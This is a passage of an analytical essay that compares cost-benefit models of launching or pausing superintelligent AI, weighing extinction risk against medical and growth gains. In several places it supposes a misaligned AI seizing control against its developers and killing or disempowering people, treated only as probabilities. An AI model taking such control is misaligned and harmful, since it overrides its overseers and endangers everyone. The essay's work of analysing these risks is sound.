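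The count also treats a death during the pause as equal to a death in an extinction. The opponent of delay defended this by assuming that AI medicine would greatly lengthen human life. With Bostrom's 1,400-year lifespan, counting the deaths equally is reasonable, since an 80-year-old who dies just before the treatments arrive loses almost as much future life as a 20-year-old.

The case against the pause depends heavily on whether AI would stop ageing or just cure some diseases. Suppose AI adds only seven years to each life, roughly the effect of halving death rates in a population that still ages. The 680 million people who die during the pause then lose seven years each, or 4.8 billion years in total. Each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths, with about 47 years lost in each, or 3.9 billion years. The pause therefore breaks even if it cuts extinction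 risk by about 1.2 percentage points, instead of 8.3. A ten-year pause that halves a 2% risk cuts it by one point, so it nearly breaks even.

By contrast, a delay between launch and new medical treatments does not by itself reduce the number of deaths a pause causes. If treatments arrive 20 years after any launch, a launch in 2027 would bring them in 2047, and a launch in 2037 would bring them in 2057. The pause would still cause ten years of deaths, but between 2047 and 2057 instead of between 2027 and 2037. The number could even be higher, because yearly deaths are rising as the world's population ages.

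A delay in medical gains matters more with discounting, because the deaths caused by the pause then lie decades ahead while the extinction risk remains close. In Bostrom's timing model with safety progress of 10% a year, a 20-year medical delay lowers the risk at which people should launch only from 18.6% to 18.3% without discounting. At a 3% discount rate, the same delay lowers that risk from 15% to 7%.

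### Would a pause reduce the risk by enough?

Nanda accepted that a pause is not worthwhile if it lowers the risk by less than about one percentage point a year and future lives are given no weight. But the 1% in the essay was a defensible minimum rather than a best guess, and Nanda expected a pause to lower the risk by notably more than one point a year.

Another participant in the debate put the chance that AI would seize control against its developers' wishes at 30%. The participant guessed that such a takeover would kill half of humanity on average, and that the harm to survivors would make the outcome about as bad for people alive today as the death of three-fifths of them. The total danger is then equivalent to an 18% chance of extinction. A well-timed two-year pause that halved this danger would lower it by nine percentage points, six times the 1.5 points needed to break even.

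The proposed pause would begin only when AI systems could automate AI research and seemed likely to become vastly superhuman within a year. Without a pause, researchers might have only a few months to work on safety with these systems, and developers might devote about 7% of their effort to it. The participant imagined two extra years, roughly ten times as long, with about 70% of the effort going to safety. This work would happen when researchers could study the most relevant systems.

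The opponent of delay estimated the risk of death from AI at about 4% and doubted that a one-year pause would reduce it much, arguing that safety research depends on feedback from developing AI and using it in the real world, which a pause would interrupt. If the risk is 4%, a two-year pause would have to reduce it by more than a third to break even.

The advocate of a pause put the chance of literal extinction at about 6%, surprisingly close to the other estimate. Halving that risk would cut it by three percentage points, which is still more than the 1.5 points needed to justify a two-year pause. The disagreement is therefore less about the chance of extinction than about how much a pause would reduce it and how bad a takeover would be for the survivors. No evidence in the debate settles either question. The argument about extra time and effort makes some reduction plausible but does not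 show that the risk would fall by half.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Development might continue in secret or move to less careful groups. Hardware and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI would advance more abruptly once the pause ended. A temporary halt might become permanent. He finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because this kind of pause ends when a competitor catches up. He puts current leads at no more than a few months. A three-month pause would mean about 16 million deaths on the simple count, so it would need to lower the risk by only 0.2 percentage points to offset them.

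### Saving lives while the pause lasts

The count of 680 million also assumes that a pause would delay all the medical progress AI could bring. Nanda thought better policies could achieve many of the benefits of a pause while still allowing much better biotechnology research. The advocate of a two-year pause suggested that people could even spend about ten years using human-controlled AI systems no more capable than top human experts, and that these might substantially reduce deaths in the meantime. If they prevented a quarter of the deaths, the break-even for a ten-year pause would fall from 8.3 to 6.2 percentage points.

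Slow clinical trials could limit how many lives weaker AI saves during a pause, but they could also reduce the number of deaths the pause causes. Suppose a superintelligence launched today would need 20 years to get its treatments to everyone, with half of that time spent on trials and on building clinics and factories. If weaker AI could find suitable treatments and people could do this preparatory work during a ten-year pause, the treatments might arrive on the same date with or without the pause, which would then cause no extra deaths. This case is optimistic because it requires weaker AI to make the main discoveries, but it shows that the number of deaths a pause causes depends on what else has to happen before a cure reaches patients.

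One participant proposed funding longevity research directly, and estimated that the AI industry was spending about $200 billion a year on research in 2025, while longevity research received far less than $10 billion. Another participant, who favoured slowing AI down, doubted that this would extend life as well as AI would, because people have not been very good at turning money into medical progress on demand. Neither participant estimated how many deaths the extra money could prevent.

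### How much weight the deaths receive

Most people who died during a pause would be old. Nanda pointed out that a slower path suits people in their twenties, who are unlikely to die of natural causes in the next 20 years. The opponent of delay replied that, at 2019 death rates, a 25-year-old American man has a 4.3% chance of dying before he is 45, and that most young people have older relatives they care about. Bostrom expects concern for relatives to have little overall effect on the best launch date, because young people may want an earlier launch for their grandparents' sake, while grandparents may want a later and safer one for their grandchildren.

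The advocate of a two-year pause thought that most people care more about children growing up, and about humanity continuing for at least several generations, than about defeating ageing. On this view, people using ordinary moral judgement would accept something like 0.1 percentage points of extra risk to avoid a year's delay, far less than the yearly death rate of about 0.8%. A ten-year pause would then be justified if it lowered the risk by at least one percentage point, so halving a 2% risk would be just enough.

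The opponent put the figure closer to one percentage point a year and pointed to how much people spend on healthcare compared with preventing extinction. The advocate answered that people also spend very little on research against ageing. The opponent argued that much of ordinary medicine, such as anti-smoking campaigns, slows the same bodily damage without being called ageing research, and the advocate partly agreed. Health budgets show that people value extra years in old age, but they are weak evidence of exactly how much extinction risk people would accept for those years, because few people have had to choose between a cure for ageing and a lower risk of extinction.

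Counting future generations would usually strengthen the case for a pause, since extinction would also prevent them from being born. The opponent of delay disputed this too, arguing that AI systems might build a civilisation as valuable as a human one after humanity was gone. Others replied that such systems might not be conscious or care about anything that people value. Even if the opponent is right, extinction would still kill the people alive at the launch.

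Another objection to the rule was that accepting a 1% risk of extinction every year to avoid delaying AI would give people a 63% chance of dying out within a century. But these models treat the launch of superintelligence as a one-time risk, and a successful launch leaves no further delay to avoid. The objection would apply only if each new generation of AI brought a new extinction risk along with its health gains.

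## Is a chance of extinction the same as a chance of dying?

Every cutoff so far treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of one person in ten. The argument for this is that each person has a 90% chance of living in both cases, so people who care only about their own survival have no reason to prefer either. If no individual has a reason to prefer one, it is hard to see why society should.

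Most people also care about others, which can make a risk of extinction seem either better or worse than an equal risk of individual death. Consider a family of five. If one person in ten dies at random, the chance that all five survive is only 59%, but the chance that all five die is one in 100,000. With a 10% risk of extinction, there is a 90% chance that all five survive and a 10% chance that they all die. Someone who dreads bereavement might prefer the risk of extinction, while someone who wants the family to continue would much prefer the individual risks.

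### When later generations count

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that, if all generations count equally, the difference between 99% of people dying and everyone dying is far greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 99% of people dying, because only extinction prevents every later generation from being born. This suggests that a 99% chance of extinction is much worse than the certain death of 99% of people.

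Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, point out that Parfit's argument requires the population to recover. They test this with three standard models of fertility:

- Where social norms determine family size, survivors have no more children each than they would have had anyway. A catastrophe that kills half of humanity then leaves the population half as large as it would otherwise have been, forever. For a planner who adds up all future lives, this is exactly as bad as a 50% chance of extinction.
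- Where natural resources limit the population, survivors have more resources each and raise more children until the loss disappears. Extinction is then far worse than an equal share of deaths.
- Where parents weigh children against their own consumption, a shortage of workers raises wages and makes time spent on childcare more costly. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, a catastrophe that kills 35% of people eventually lowers the population by more than 80%. They take this only as proof that such an effect is possible.

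Jones's planner is in the first situation because Jones holds births at a fixed percentage of the population. A loss of 10% is therefore permanent, and the symmetry holds even though the planner counts future generations. The second model gives Parfit's argument its best support but fits the modern world poorly, since fertility has fallen as incomes have risen. So caring about future people doesn't automatically make a chance of extinction worse than the death of an equal share of the population, but believing that humanity's survival matters in itself does.

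### What an extra aversion to extinction does to the cutoffs

Jones notes that rejecting the symmetry could lead to more conservative cutoffs. He doesn't estimate how much lower they would be, but the general rule is easy to extend. Let w be how many times worse extinction is than the models assume, and let x again be the proportion by which a successful AI raises the value of the future. If the value without AI is 1, success adds x and extinction costs w. The gamble breaks even when (1 − δ) × x = δ × w, which gives

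risk cutoff = x/(w + x)

| Assumptions | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 10 | w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, γ = 2: 10% growth alone | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Jones, γ = 2: 10% growth and death rate halved | 29% | 17% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Bostrom: 40 years to 60, no discounting | 33% | 20% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Bostrom: 40 years to 1,400, no discounting | 97% | 94% | 77% | 25% |
| Bostrom: 40 years to 1,400, ρ = 3% | 44% | 28% | 7.3% | 0.8% |

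A higher w also makes the size of the health gain matter more. At w = 1, a life expectancy of 1,400 years justifies about three times as much risk as one of 60 years. At w = 100, it justifies about 50 times as much, because the cutoff is no longer close to its upper limit of 100%.

There is no agreed value for w. In *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*, Karnofsky asks whether preventing extinction is like saving the 8 billion people alive now, the 80 billion who will live over the next ten generations, or the 625 quadrillion who could ever be born. These answers imply weights of 1, 10 and 78 million. With a weight of 78 million, even Bostrom's undiscounted cutoff falls to about one in 2.3 million.

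Such large weights include the value of future people who would never be born if humanity went extinct, but not the value of any years AI would add to their lives. If AI lengthened every later life by the same proportion, the weight would cancel out, as it does in Jones's revised model. A high w therefore makes sense for someone who expects medicine to help later generations with or without AI, or who values humanity's survival separately from the length of individual lives.

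Readers of Bostrom's paper disagreed about how much ordinary people care whether humanity survives. One took falling birth rates and low savings as signs that people care little about posterity. Another replied that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their current citizens and often leave debts to the next generation.

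This evidence shows that people give future generations less weight than themselves, but not that they would be indifferent to extinction. A couple who decide against having children can still expect humanity to continue through other people's children. A person-affecting view doesn't require indifference either, because the people who want humanity to continue already exist. Bostrom agreed that people have this preference, but his model counts only the length and quality of their lives.

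Even a modest w substantially lowers the extinction risk that Jones's model tolerates. In the debate about pausing AI, one participant thought people would accept about 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk to avoid a year's delay, although about 0.8% of people die each year. If AI could prevent all those deaths, this implies a w of about eight, which lowers the tolerated risk from 29.0% to 4.9%. By coincidence, 4.9% is also the risk Jones finds worth taking for growth alone when extinction has no extra weight.

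### Killing 97% of people to benefit the other 3%

In footnote 21 of his paper, Bostrom notes that the risk of doom can be read as the expected share of humanity that dies when superintelligence is launched. A reader imagined a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The average is 42 years per person, slightly more than the 40 they have without AI. The go/no-go model therefore rates this launch the same as one with a 97% chance of extinction and a 3% chance that everyone gets a life expectancy of 1,400 years.

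The reader then argued that anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should prefer the certain deaths to the gamble with extinction, because the survivors could have descendants. But almost everyone would find that deal horrible, so the gamble, which is worse, should be unacceptable too. This holds even if fairness and keeping families together matter, because a lottery could give everyone the same risk and select whole groups of relatives and friends.

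The argument also applies to risks less extreme than 97%. If the risk starts at 50% and safety research lowers it by 5% a year, it is best in Bostrom's timing model to launch when the risk has fallen to 32%. Life expectancy is then 774 years. The equivalent deal would kill about one person in three so that the rest could live for centuries.

Besides his general warning that the go/no-go model leaves out much that matters, Bostrom had two replies. One was that killing people may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the results are the same. The other was that everyone in a lottery has the same expected lifespan before the draw, but afterwards 97% are dead and 3% can expect 1,400 years. Some egalitarians object to such unequal outcomes, especially when they don't result from anyone's effort or choices. The reader admitted overlooking this but thought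 the argument still held.

The point about killing explains some of the horror, since most people object to deliberate killing whatever the benefits. It is a better defence of people who fail to stop AI than of people who launch it, because a developer who releases a system knowing it has a 97% chance of killing everyone is also imposing that risk on people who haven't agreed to it.

Extinction treats everyone equally, so a person who cared enough about equal outcomes would prefer a 97% chance that everyone dies to the certain death of 97% of people. Defending the gamble on these grounds requires valuing equality more than the survival of any humans at all, which few people who want humanity to continue would accept.

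The reader's argument is also incomplete, because the certain deaths are clearly preferable only to someone who expects the population to recover or values humanity's survival in itself. If the population never recovers, the survivors' descendants will be 3% as numerous as humanity would otherwise have been. For a planner who simply adds up lives, that is no better than a 3% chance of keeping everyone.

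Bostrom's arithmetic is still correct after this exchange, because both deals do raise life expectancy slightly. But the exchange gives a good reason not to treat a rise in average life expectancy as enough to justify a launch, because the average can rise when 3% of people receive an enormous benefit and everyone else dies.

### Births can make up for deaths but not for extinction

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner explain why a family or a society might fear extinction more than the same risk of individual deaths. They extend the perpetual-youth model so that each year humanity has a chance M of going extinct and, if it survives, each person has a chance m of dying.

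For a selfish individual, as in Jones's model, the two risks are interchangeable, and the yearly weight on the future is (1 − M) × (1 − m), where M is the extinction risk and m is individual mortality. A dynasty, meaning a family line that values its descendants' consumption as much as its own, also counts births, so with a birth rate of b its yearly weight is (1 − M) × (1 − m) × (1 + b). When births exactly replace deaths, the last two factors multiply to 1, leaving 1 − M. The dynasty can then ignore individual mortality, because it will have living members to enjoy the future as long as humanity survives.

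The difference becomes very large over time. A dynasty that loses 10% of its members every year and replaces them can continue indefinitely, but one with a 10% yearly risk of extinction has a 35% chance of lasting a decade and a 0.5% chance of lasting 50 years.

Growiec and Prettner also consider the "selfish gene" view, which values descendants by the genes they share. A child carries only about half of a parent's genes, so replacing each death with one birth makes up for only part of the loss. They call this fraction α, a number between 0 and 1.

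The table applies these views to Jones's health gain, in which the death rate falls from 1% to 0.5%. The discount rate for all reasons other than death is 1%. The population stays constant, so births fall when deaths do. The selfish-gene row uses an α of 0.5 as an illustration.

| Whose interests count | Yearly weight on the future | Health-only cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| A selfish individual | (1 − M) × (1 − m) | 25% |
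| A "selfish gene" | (1 − M) × (1 − m)^(1−α) | 17% |
| A dynasty or a planner for all humanity | 1 − M | 0% |

The same medical progress can therefore justify accepting a one-in-four risk of extinction or no risk at all. If births don't respond to the fall in deaths, as Jones assumes, the dynasty and the planner value a lower death rate as much as the individual does. Even then, a planner who cares only about average well-being at each date places no value on a lower death rate, because a larger population is no better to this planner.

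The 0% depends on the strong moral assumption that a newborn's years fully make up for the years somebody else has lost. This assumption simplifies calculating a society's total consumption, but few people would accept it as a reason to leave a disease uncured. On Bostrom's person-affecting view, newborns don't make up for the dead at all, so the individual's row applies.

The "paradox" in the title is that fear of extinction can weaken the motive to prevent it. A higher yearly risk of extinction makes everyone discount the future more, no matter how much they care about their descendants. It also makes longer lives less valuable. If other dangers added a 1% yearly risk of extinction, with or without AI, Jones's health-only cutoff would fall from 25% to 17%.

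### Tolerable risk when AI brings only growth

Growiec and Prettner's other paper, *The Economics of p(doom)*, shows how much extinction risk is tolerable when AI doesn't reduce individual mortality. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. If AI takes over the economy and shares human goals, growth rises to between 5% and 40%. If it takes over without sharing them, everyone dies at once. As in Jones's model, the tolerable risk is the chance of extinction at which the planner is indifferent between a takeover and no takeover. The table gives the April 2026 version's results at a discount rate of 3%.

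| Growth after a successful takeover | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.7% | 0.11% | 0.0005% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.18% | 0.0009% |
| 30% | 45% | 0.28% | 0.0012% |
| 40% | 53% | 0.30% | 0.0012% |

With risk aversion above 1, an eightfold increase in growth less than triples the tolerable risk, which stays below a third of one percent.

However, these planners have no special aversion to extinction. At γ = 1.5 and 30% growth, the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. At a 3% discount rate, life 196 years from now has 0.28% of the weight of life today, so losing everything after that date is about as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now.

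Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that humanity may be less willing to risk extinction than individuals are to risk their own deaths. They suggest that a higher discount rate could represent this extra aversion. That doesn't work for an immediate, one-time risk, because at γ = 1.5 and 30% growth, raising the discount rate from 1% to 3% increases the tolerable risk from 0.22% to 0.28%. Extra aversion to extinction should lower the tolerable risk, as a weight such as w does.

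The percentages are also tiny in large part because of how the model values life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum subsistence level, and their results correspond to present consumption of about 47,000 times that minimum. At that level, people today are already so close to the utility ceiling that growth can add almost nothing. A year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption at γ = 1.5 and 47,000 years at γ = 2, compared with six years in Jones's model.

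With Jones's value of six and 30% growth, the tolerable risk would be 16% at γ = 1.5 and 8% at γ = 2. Even infinite consumption would raise these figures only to 19% and 9%. The model therefore supports the conclusion that faster growth soon stops justifying more risk, but it doesn't show that the acceptable risk is close to zero.

AI might also protect humanity from other causes of extinction, for example by designing vaccines or helping countries to disarm. Growiec and Prettner treat this protection as equivalent to Jones's mortality cut, though they warn that AI could make such dangers worse. The potential benefit is much smaller than from preventing ordinary deaths. They think humanity would last at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural risks, and that nuclear and biological weapons might shorten this by a factor of 10 or 100. Even if humanity could expect just 3,000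 more years, halving the yearly extinction risk would justify a launch risk of only slightly over half a percent at a 3% discount rate.

A cut in individual mortality would change Growiec and Prettner's results far more. Suppose one percentage point of the 3% discount rate reflects people's own yearly chance of dying, and a successful AI halves that chance. With everything else in their model unchanged, the tolerable risk at 30% growth rises from 0.28% to 17% at γ = 1.5, and from 0.0012% to 17% at γ = 2. If births offset individual deaths completely, the tolerable risk doesn't rise.

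## The models compared on the same inputs

The published cutoffs range from less than 1% to 97%. Most of this disagreement comes from the inputs, which differ in almost every row of the table below.

| Model | Yearly death rate without AI → with AI | When it falls | Whose lives count | Discount rate | Can the launch wait? | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economics of p(doom)*, 30% growth, γ = 1.5 | No change | Never | Society as a whole | 3% | No | 0.28% |
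| Jones (2023), 10% growth alone, γ = 2 | 1% → 1% | Never | Everyone alive at each date | 1%, after subtracting births | No | 4.9% |
| The same, with a health gain | 1% → 0.5% | At adoption | Everyone alive at each date | 1%, after subtracting births | No | 29.0% |
| The same, with more weight on the future | 1% → 0.5% | At adoption | Everyone alive at each date | −0.45%, after subtracting births | No | 91.2% |
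| Jones (2024), 10% growth, γ = 3 | 1% → 0.5% | At adoption | Every generation | 1% within a lifetime, any social rate | No | About 25% |
| Bostrom, now or never | 2.5% → 0.07% | At launch | People alive today | 0% | No | 97% |
| The same, with discounting | 2.5% → 0.07% | At launch | People alive today | 3% | No | 44% |
| Bostrom, risk falls by 10% a year | 2.5% → 0.07% | At launch | People alive today | 0% | Yes | 19% |
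| The same, with discounting | 2.5% → 0.07% | At launch | People alive today | 3% | Yes | 15% |

The last two rows give launch cutoffs, the highest risks at which launching at once is better than waiting.

### Why Jones and Bostrom disagree

The next table uses the health-only formula, f × m0/(m0 + ρ), to compare both models on the same scale for three mortality cuts. Jones assumes a death rate of 1% without AI, and Bostrom assumes 2.5%.

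| Death rate without AI | Discount rate | AI removes 10% of deaths | AI removes 50% | AI removes 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 2.5% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| 1% | 3% | 2.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 2.5% | 1% | 7% | 36% | 71% |
| 2.5% | 3% | 4.5% | 23% | 45% |

Jones's assumptions give a health-only cutoff of 25%. If AI instead removed 97% of deaths, as Bostrom assumes, the cutoff would be 49%. Also raising the death rate assumed without AI to Bostrom's 2.5% would bring the cutoff to 69%, and removing the discounting as well would bring it to Bostrom's 97%.

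How much each difference contributes depends on the order of the changes. Removing discounting first raises the cutoff from 25% to 50%. The larger mortality cut then raises it to 97%. The death rate without AI makes no difference in this order because, without discounting, the cutoff depends only on the share of deaths that AI prevents.

With the same three inputs, the two models give the same health-only cutoff, even though Jones counts future generations and Bostrom doesn't. In Jones's 2023 model, births matter only through the effective discount rate, so a planner with an effective rate of 3% tolerates the same risk for the same health gain as a selfish person who discounts at 3%. The ethical difference between the models matters when it changes the discount rate, or when births fall along with deaths.

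### Which inputs matter most

The health-only formula leaves out wealth, delays and any special aversion to extinction. The next table compares these with the other inputs by starting from Jones's 29.0% and changing one assumption at a time. That figure is for γ = 2, growth of 10% and a death rate that falls from 1% to 0.5%.

| Input | Range | Cutoff | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
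| Share of deaths that AI removes | 0% to 100% | 4.9% to 53% | 48 |
| Effective discount rate | 3% to 0% | 18% to 52% | 34 |
| Risk aversion, γ | 3 to 1.01 | 26.5% to 57% | 31 |
| How much worse extinction is than the model assumes | 10 times to no worse | 3.9% to 29% | 25 |
| Whether births fall as much as deaths | Yes or no | 4.9% or 29% | 24 |
| Yearly fall in AI risk if the launch can wait | 10% to none | 5% to 29% | 24 |
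| Delay before the death rate falls | 40 years to none | 17.5% to 29% | 11.5 |
| Death rate without AI, halved in each case | 1% to 2.5% | 29% to 40% | 11 |
| Value of a life-year, in years of consumption | 9 to 2.8 | 28% to 33% | 5 |
| Growth with AI | 2% a year to infinite consumption | 26% to 30% | 5 |

The mortality cut has the largest effect, raising the cutoff from 4.9% to 53%. Economic growth, the benefit that Jones's paper starts with, has one of the smallest. If AI halves the death rate, the cutoff is nearly the same whether AI also makes people infinitely rich or leaves growth at 2%.

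This ranking depends on the range of values used for each parameter. Lowering the effective discount rate further, to −0.45%, would raise the cutoff to 91%, and the discount rate would then matter more than the mortality cut. Risk aversion has most of its effect when γ is close to 1. Raising γ from 1.5 to 3 lowers the cutoff only from 34% to 26.5%.

The size of the mortality cut also matters less to people who discount the future more heavily. With a death rate of 1%, raising the cut from 10% to 100% adds 90 percentage points to the health-only cutoff without discounting, but only 22.5 points at a 3% discount rate.

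If the launch can wait, the speed of safety research can matter more than anything else in the table. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, Jones's assumptions favour an immediate launch only at a risk of about 5% or less, and at 50% a year the limit is below 1%. The health gain still matters, because at the 10% rate growth alone would justify an immediate launch only up to a risk of 1.6%, rather than about 5%.

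Waiting looks less favourable in Tom Houlden's extension of Jones's first model, where AI raises growth to 30% a year, has no effect on health and brings a 1% extinction risk for each year of use. A six-month pause lowers that yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause is worthwhile only if risk aversion is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. It then raises the value of the future by up to 3.3%. In the other cases it lowers that value by up to about 0.4%, because people get the benefits of growth later.

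Safety improves about as fast as in the 10% example above, or faster, because a 5% reduction in risk over six months is about 10% a year and a 10% reduction is about 19%. But the yearly risk starts at only 1%, so the pause lowers it by at most a tenth of a percentage point, which is often too little to justify the delay. The AI also keeps creating new risk for as long as people use it, whereas in Bostrom's model the risk comes only once, at launch. Houlden later found an error in his calculation of the best length for a pause, and the corrected version favours pausing in some cases where the original didn't.

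### What halving the death rate means for people who age

Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy only if the rate is the same at every age. Peter Attia's figures for Japanese men imply that death rates double about every seven years of age, so halving them would give a 60-year-old roughly the death rate of today's 53-year-olds. Someone with 40 years left would then gain about seven years instead of 40, which lowers the undiscounted extinction-risk cutoff from 50% to 15%. So without discounting, halving real death rates has about the same effect as a 15% mortality cut in a model with a constant death rate.

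### How the cutoffs compare with estimates of the risk

A cutoff leads to a decision only when compared with an estimate of the actual risk. In February 2026, the median estimate among 59 leaders and researchers in AI safety and related fields was a 25% chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100.

If adopting AI had a 25% chance of killing everyone, the decision in Jones's model would depend on whether AI also halved the death rate. At γ = 2, the cutoff is 4.9% for growth alone, so society should reject the AI. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff is 29.0% and society should adopt it. The decision changes in the same way at γ = 3, where the cutoff rises from 1.9% to 26.5%.

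Even the lowest answer in the survey was 5%, so growth alone would not justify the gamble for any of the 59 people. A halved death rate would justify it for at least half of them. But if halving the death rate adds only about seven years to people's lives, the cutoff for a selfish 40-year-old is roughly 18%, which is below the median answer.

The commentary *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* made an earlier comparison, using a different list of risk estimates that also had a median of 25%. Three of its four cutoffs (30%, 36% and 52%) are above that median, and the commentary suggests that most of its models would favour going ahead. However, the 30% cutoff comes from Jones's model with infinite consumption and a halved death rate, and it would be 7% without the health gain.

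The option to wait can also change the decision from launching immediately to delaying. Suppose the risk starts at 25% and falls by 10% a year. In Bostrom's undiscounted model, it is best to launch after nearly three years. With Jones's growth rates and halved death rate, it is best to launch after about 15 years. If the choice were now or never, launching immediately would be best in both models.

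### When the health gain does not change the decision

The mortality assumption can reverse the decision only if the extinction risk lies between the cutoffs with and without the health gain. In Jones's 2023 model at γ = 2, this range is 4.9% to 29.0%. Many estimates of the risk lie outside it.

In a forecasting tournament, experts and skilled forecasters estimated the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The 5th percentile of their answers was about one in a million, and the 95th was 37%. Someone with the low estimate could accept the risk for economic growth alone, even with the very small cutoffs in *The Economics of p(doom)*, while someone with the high estimate should reject it in Jones's model even if AI halves the death rate.

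In his 2025 work on safety spending, Jones uses a central risk of 1%, with a range from 0% to 2%, which is much lower than the survey's median. In his revised model, growth alone justifies a risk of about 2% at γ = 2, so a 1% risk is worth taking with or without better health. At γ = 3, growth alone justifies only 0.5%, so the 1% risk is worth taking only if health also improves.

A risk below the cutoff can still be worth reducing. In Jones's spending model, people who care only about themselves should spend an average of 8% of GDP on reducing the risk from AI. The average rises to about 21% if the initial risk could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. The spending is worthwhile because, if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding even a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person.

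### What the estimates measure

The survey's 25% is not directly comparable with an extinction cutoff. It covers every cause of extinction, including nuclear war, and also counts futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Most respondents had chosen to work on these dangers, so they probably expected more risk than experts in general.

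A researcher who discussed the survey online put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at 35%. The researcher mostly agreed with a colleague's guess that a takeover would kill half of all people on average and would have a 25% chance of causing extinction. These figures imply a 9% chance of extinction and about an 18% chance that any given person would be killed. The higher figure is more relevant to Jones's and Bostrom's cutoffs, because both models count a death in a partial catastrophe the same as a death in an extinction. Both figures lie in the range where the health gain determines the result at γ = 2.

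Bostrom points out that people could tolerate a higher chance of misaligned superintelligence than of extinction, since such a system might not kill everyone. Suppose a takeover killed half of humanity and left the survivors with lives as long and as good as they would have had without AI. Jones's cutoff of 29.0% would then correspond to a 45% chance of takeover, and his cutoff of 4.9% to a 9% chance. But survivors who had permanently lost control might live much worse lives. If disempowerment were as bad as death, the original cutoffs would apply to the survey's full 25%.

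The median is also the wrong summary for a planner who is unsure which expert to believe, because a one-time decision depends on the average risk. Someone who thinks risks of 10% and 70% are equally likely, for example, faces a 40% chance of extinction. The mean answer in the survey was 34%, so a planner who gave every answer equal weight would reject Jones's gamble even with the halved death rate, but would accept it if they used the median.

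Some people forecast the danger and the health gain together, which makes the comparison more consistent. One online forecast gives an American born in 2001 a 10% chance of dying before AI as capable as humans exists, a 35% chance of being killed by it, and a 43% chance of living to see it cure ageing. Someone who lives until that AI arrives therefore has a 39% chance of being killed by it, and someone who survives it has a 78% chance of benefiting from the cure.

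If this person would otherwise live another 55 years, and the cure raised life expectancy to 1,400 years, the undiscounted cutoff would be about 95%. At a discount rate of 1%, the cutoff would be just under 50%, still above the estimated risk. At 3%, it would be 14%, which is below the estimated risk, so the person should reject the gamble despite expecting a cure for ageing. For a young person, the discount rate can therefore matter more than the prospect of centuries of extra life.

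### When tests can change the estimate

Testing an AI system before launch could replace some of these guesses with evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, a developer considers starting risks of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% equally likely, which average 50%. The developer runs a test each time safety work lowers the risk by another 20%. The system's chance of failing the test equals its current risk of catastrophe.

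By the time of the first test, safety work has reduced the average risk to 40%. A pass lowers the developer's estimate to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%. Under Jones's assumptions, only a pass would bring the estimate below the 29.0% cutoff. In Bostrom's model, the developer can also keep waiting, and the best policy is to launch early if the system repeatedly passes and continue safety work if it keeps failing.
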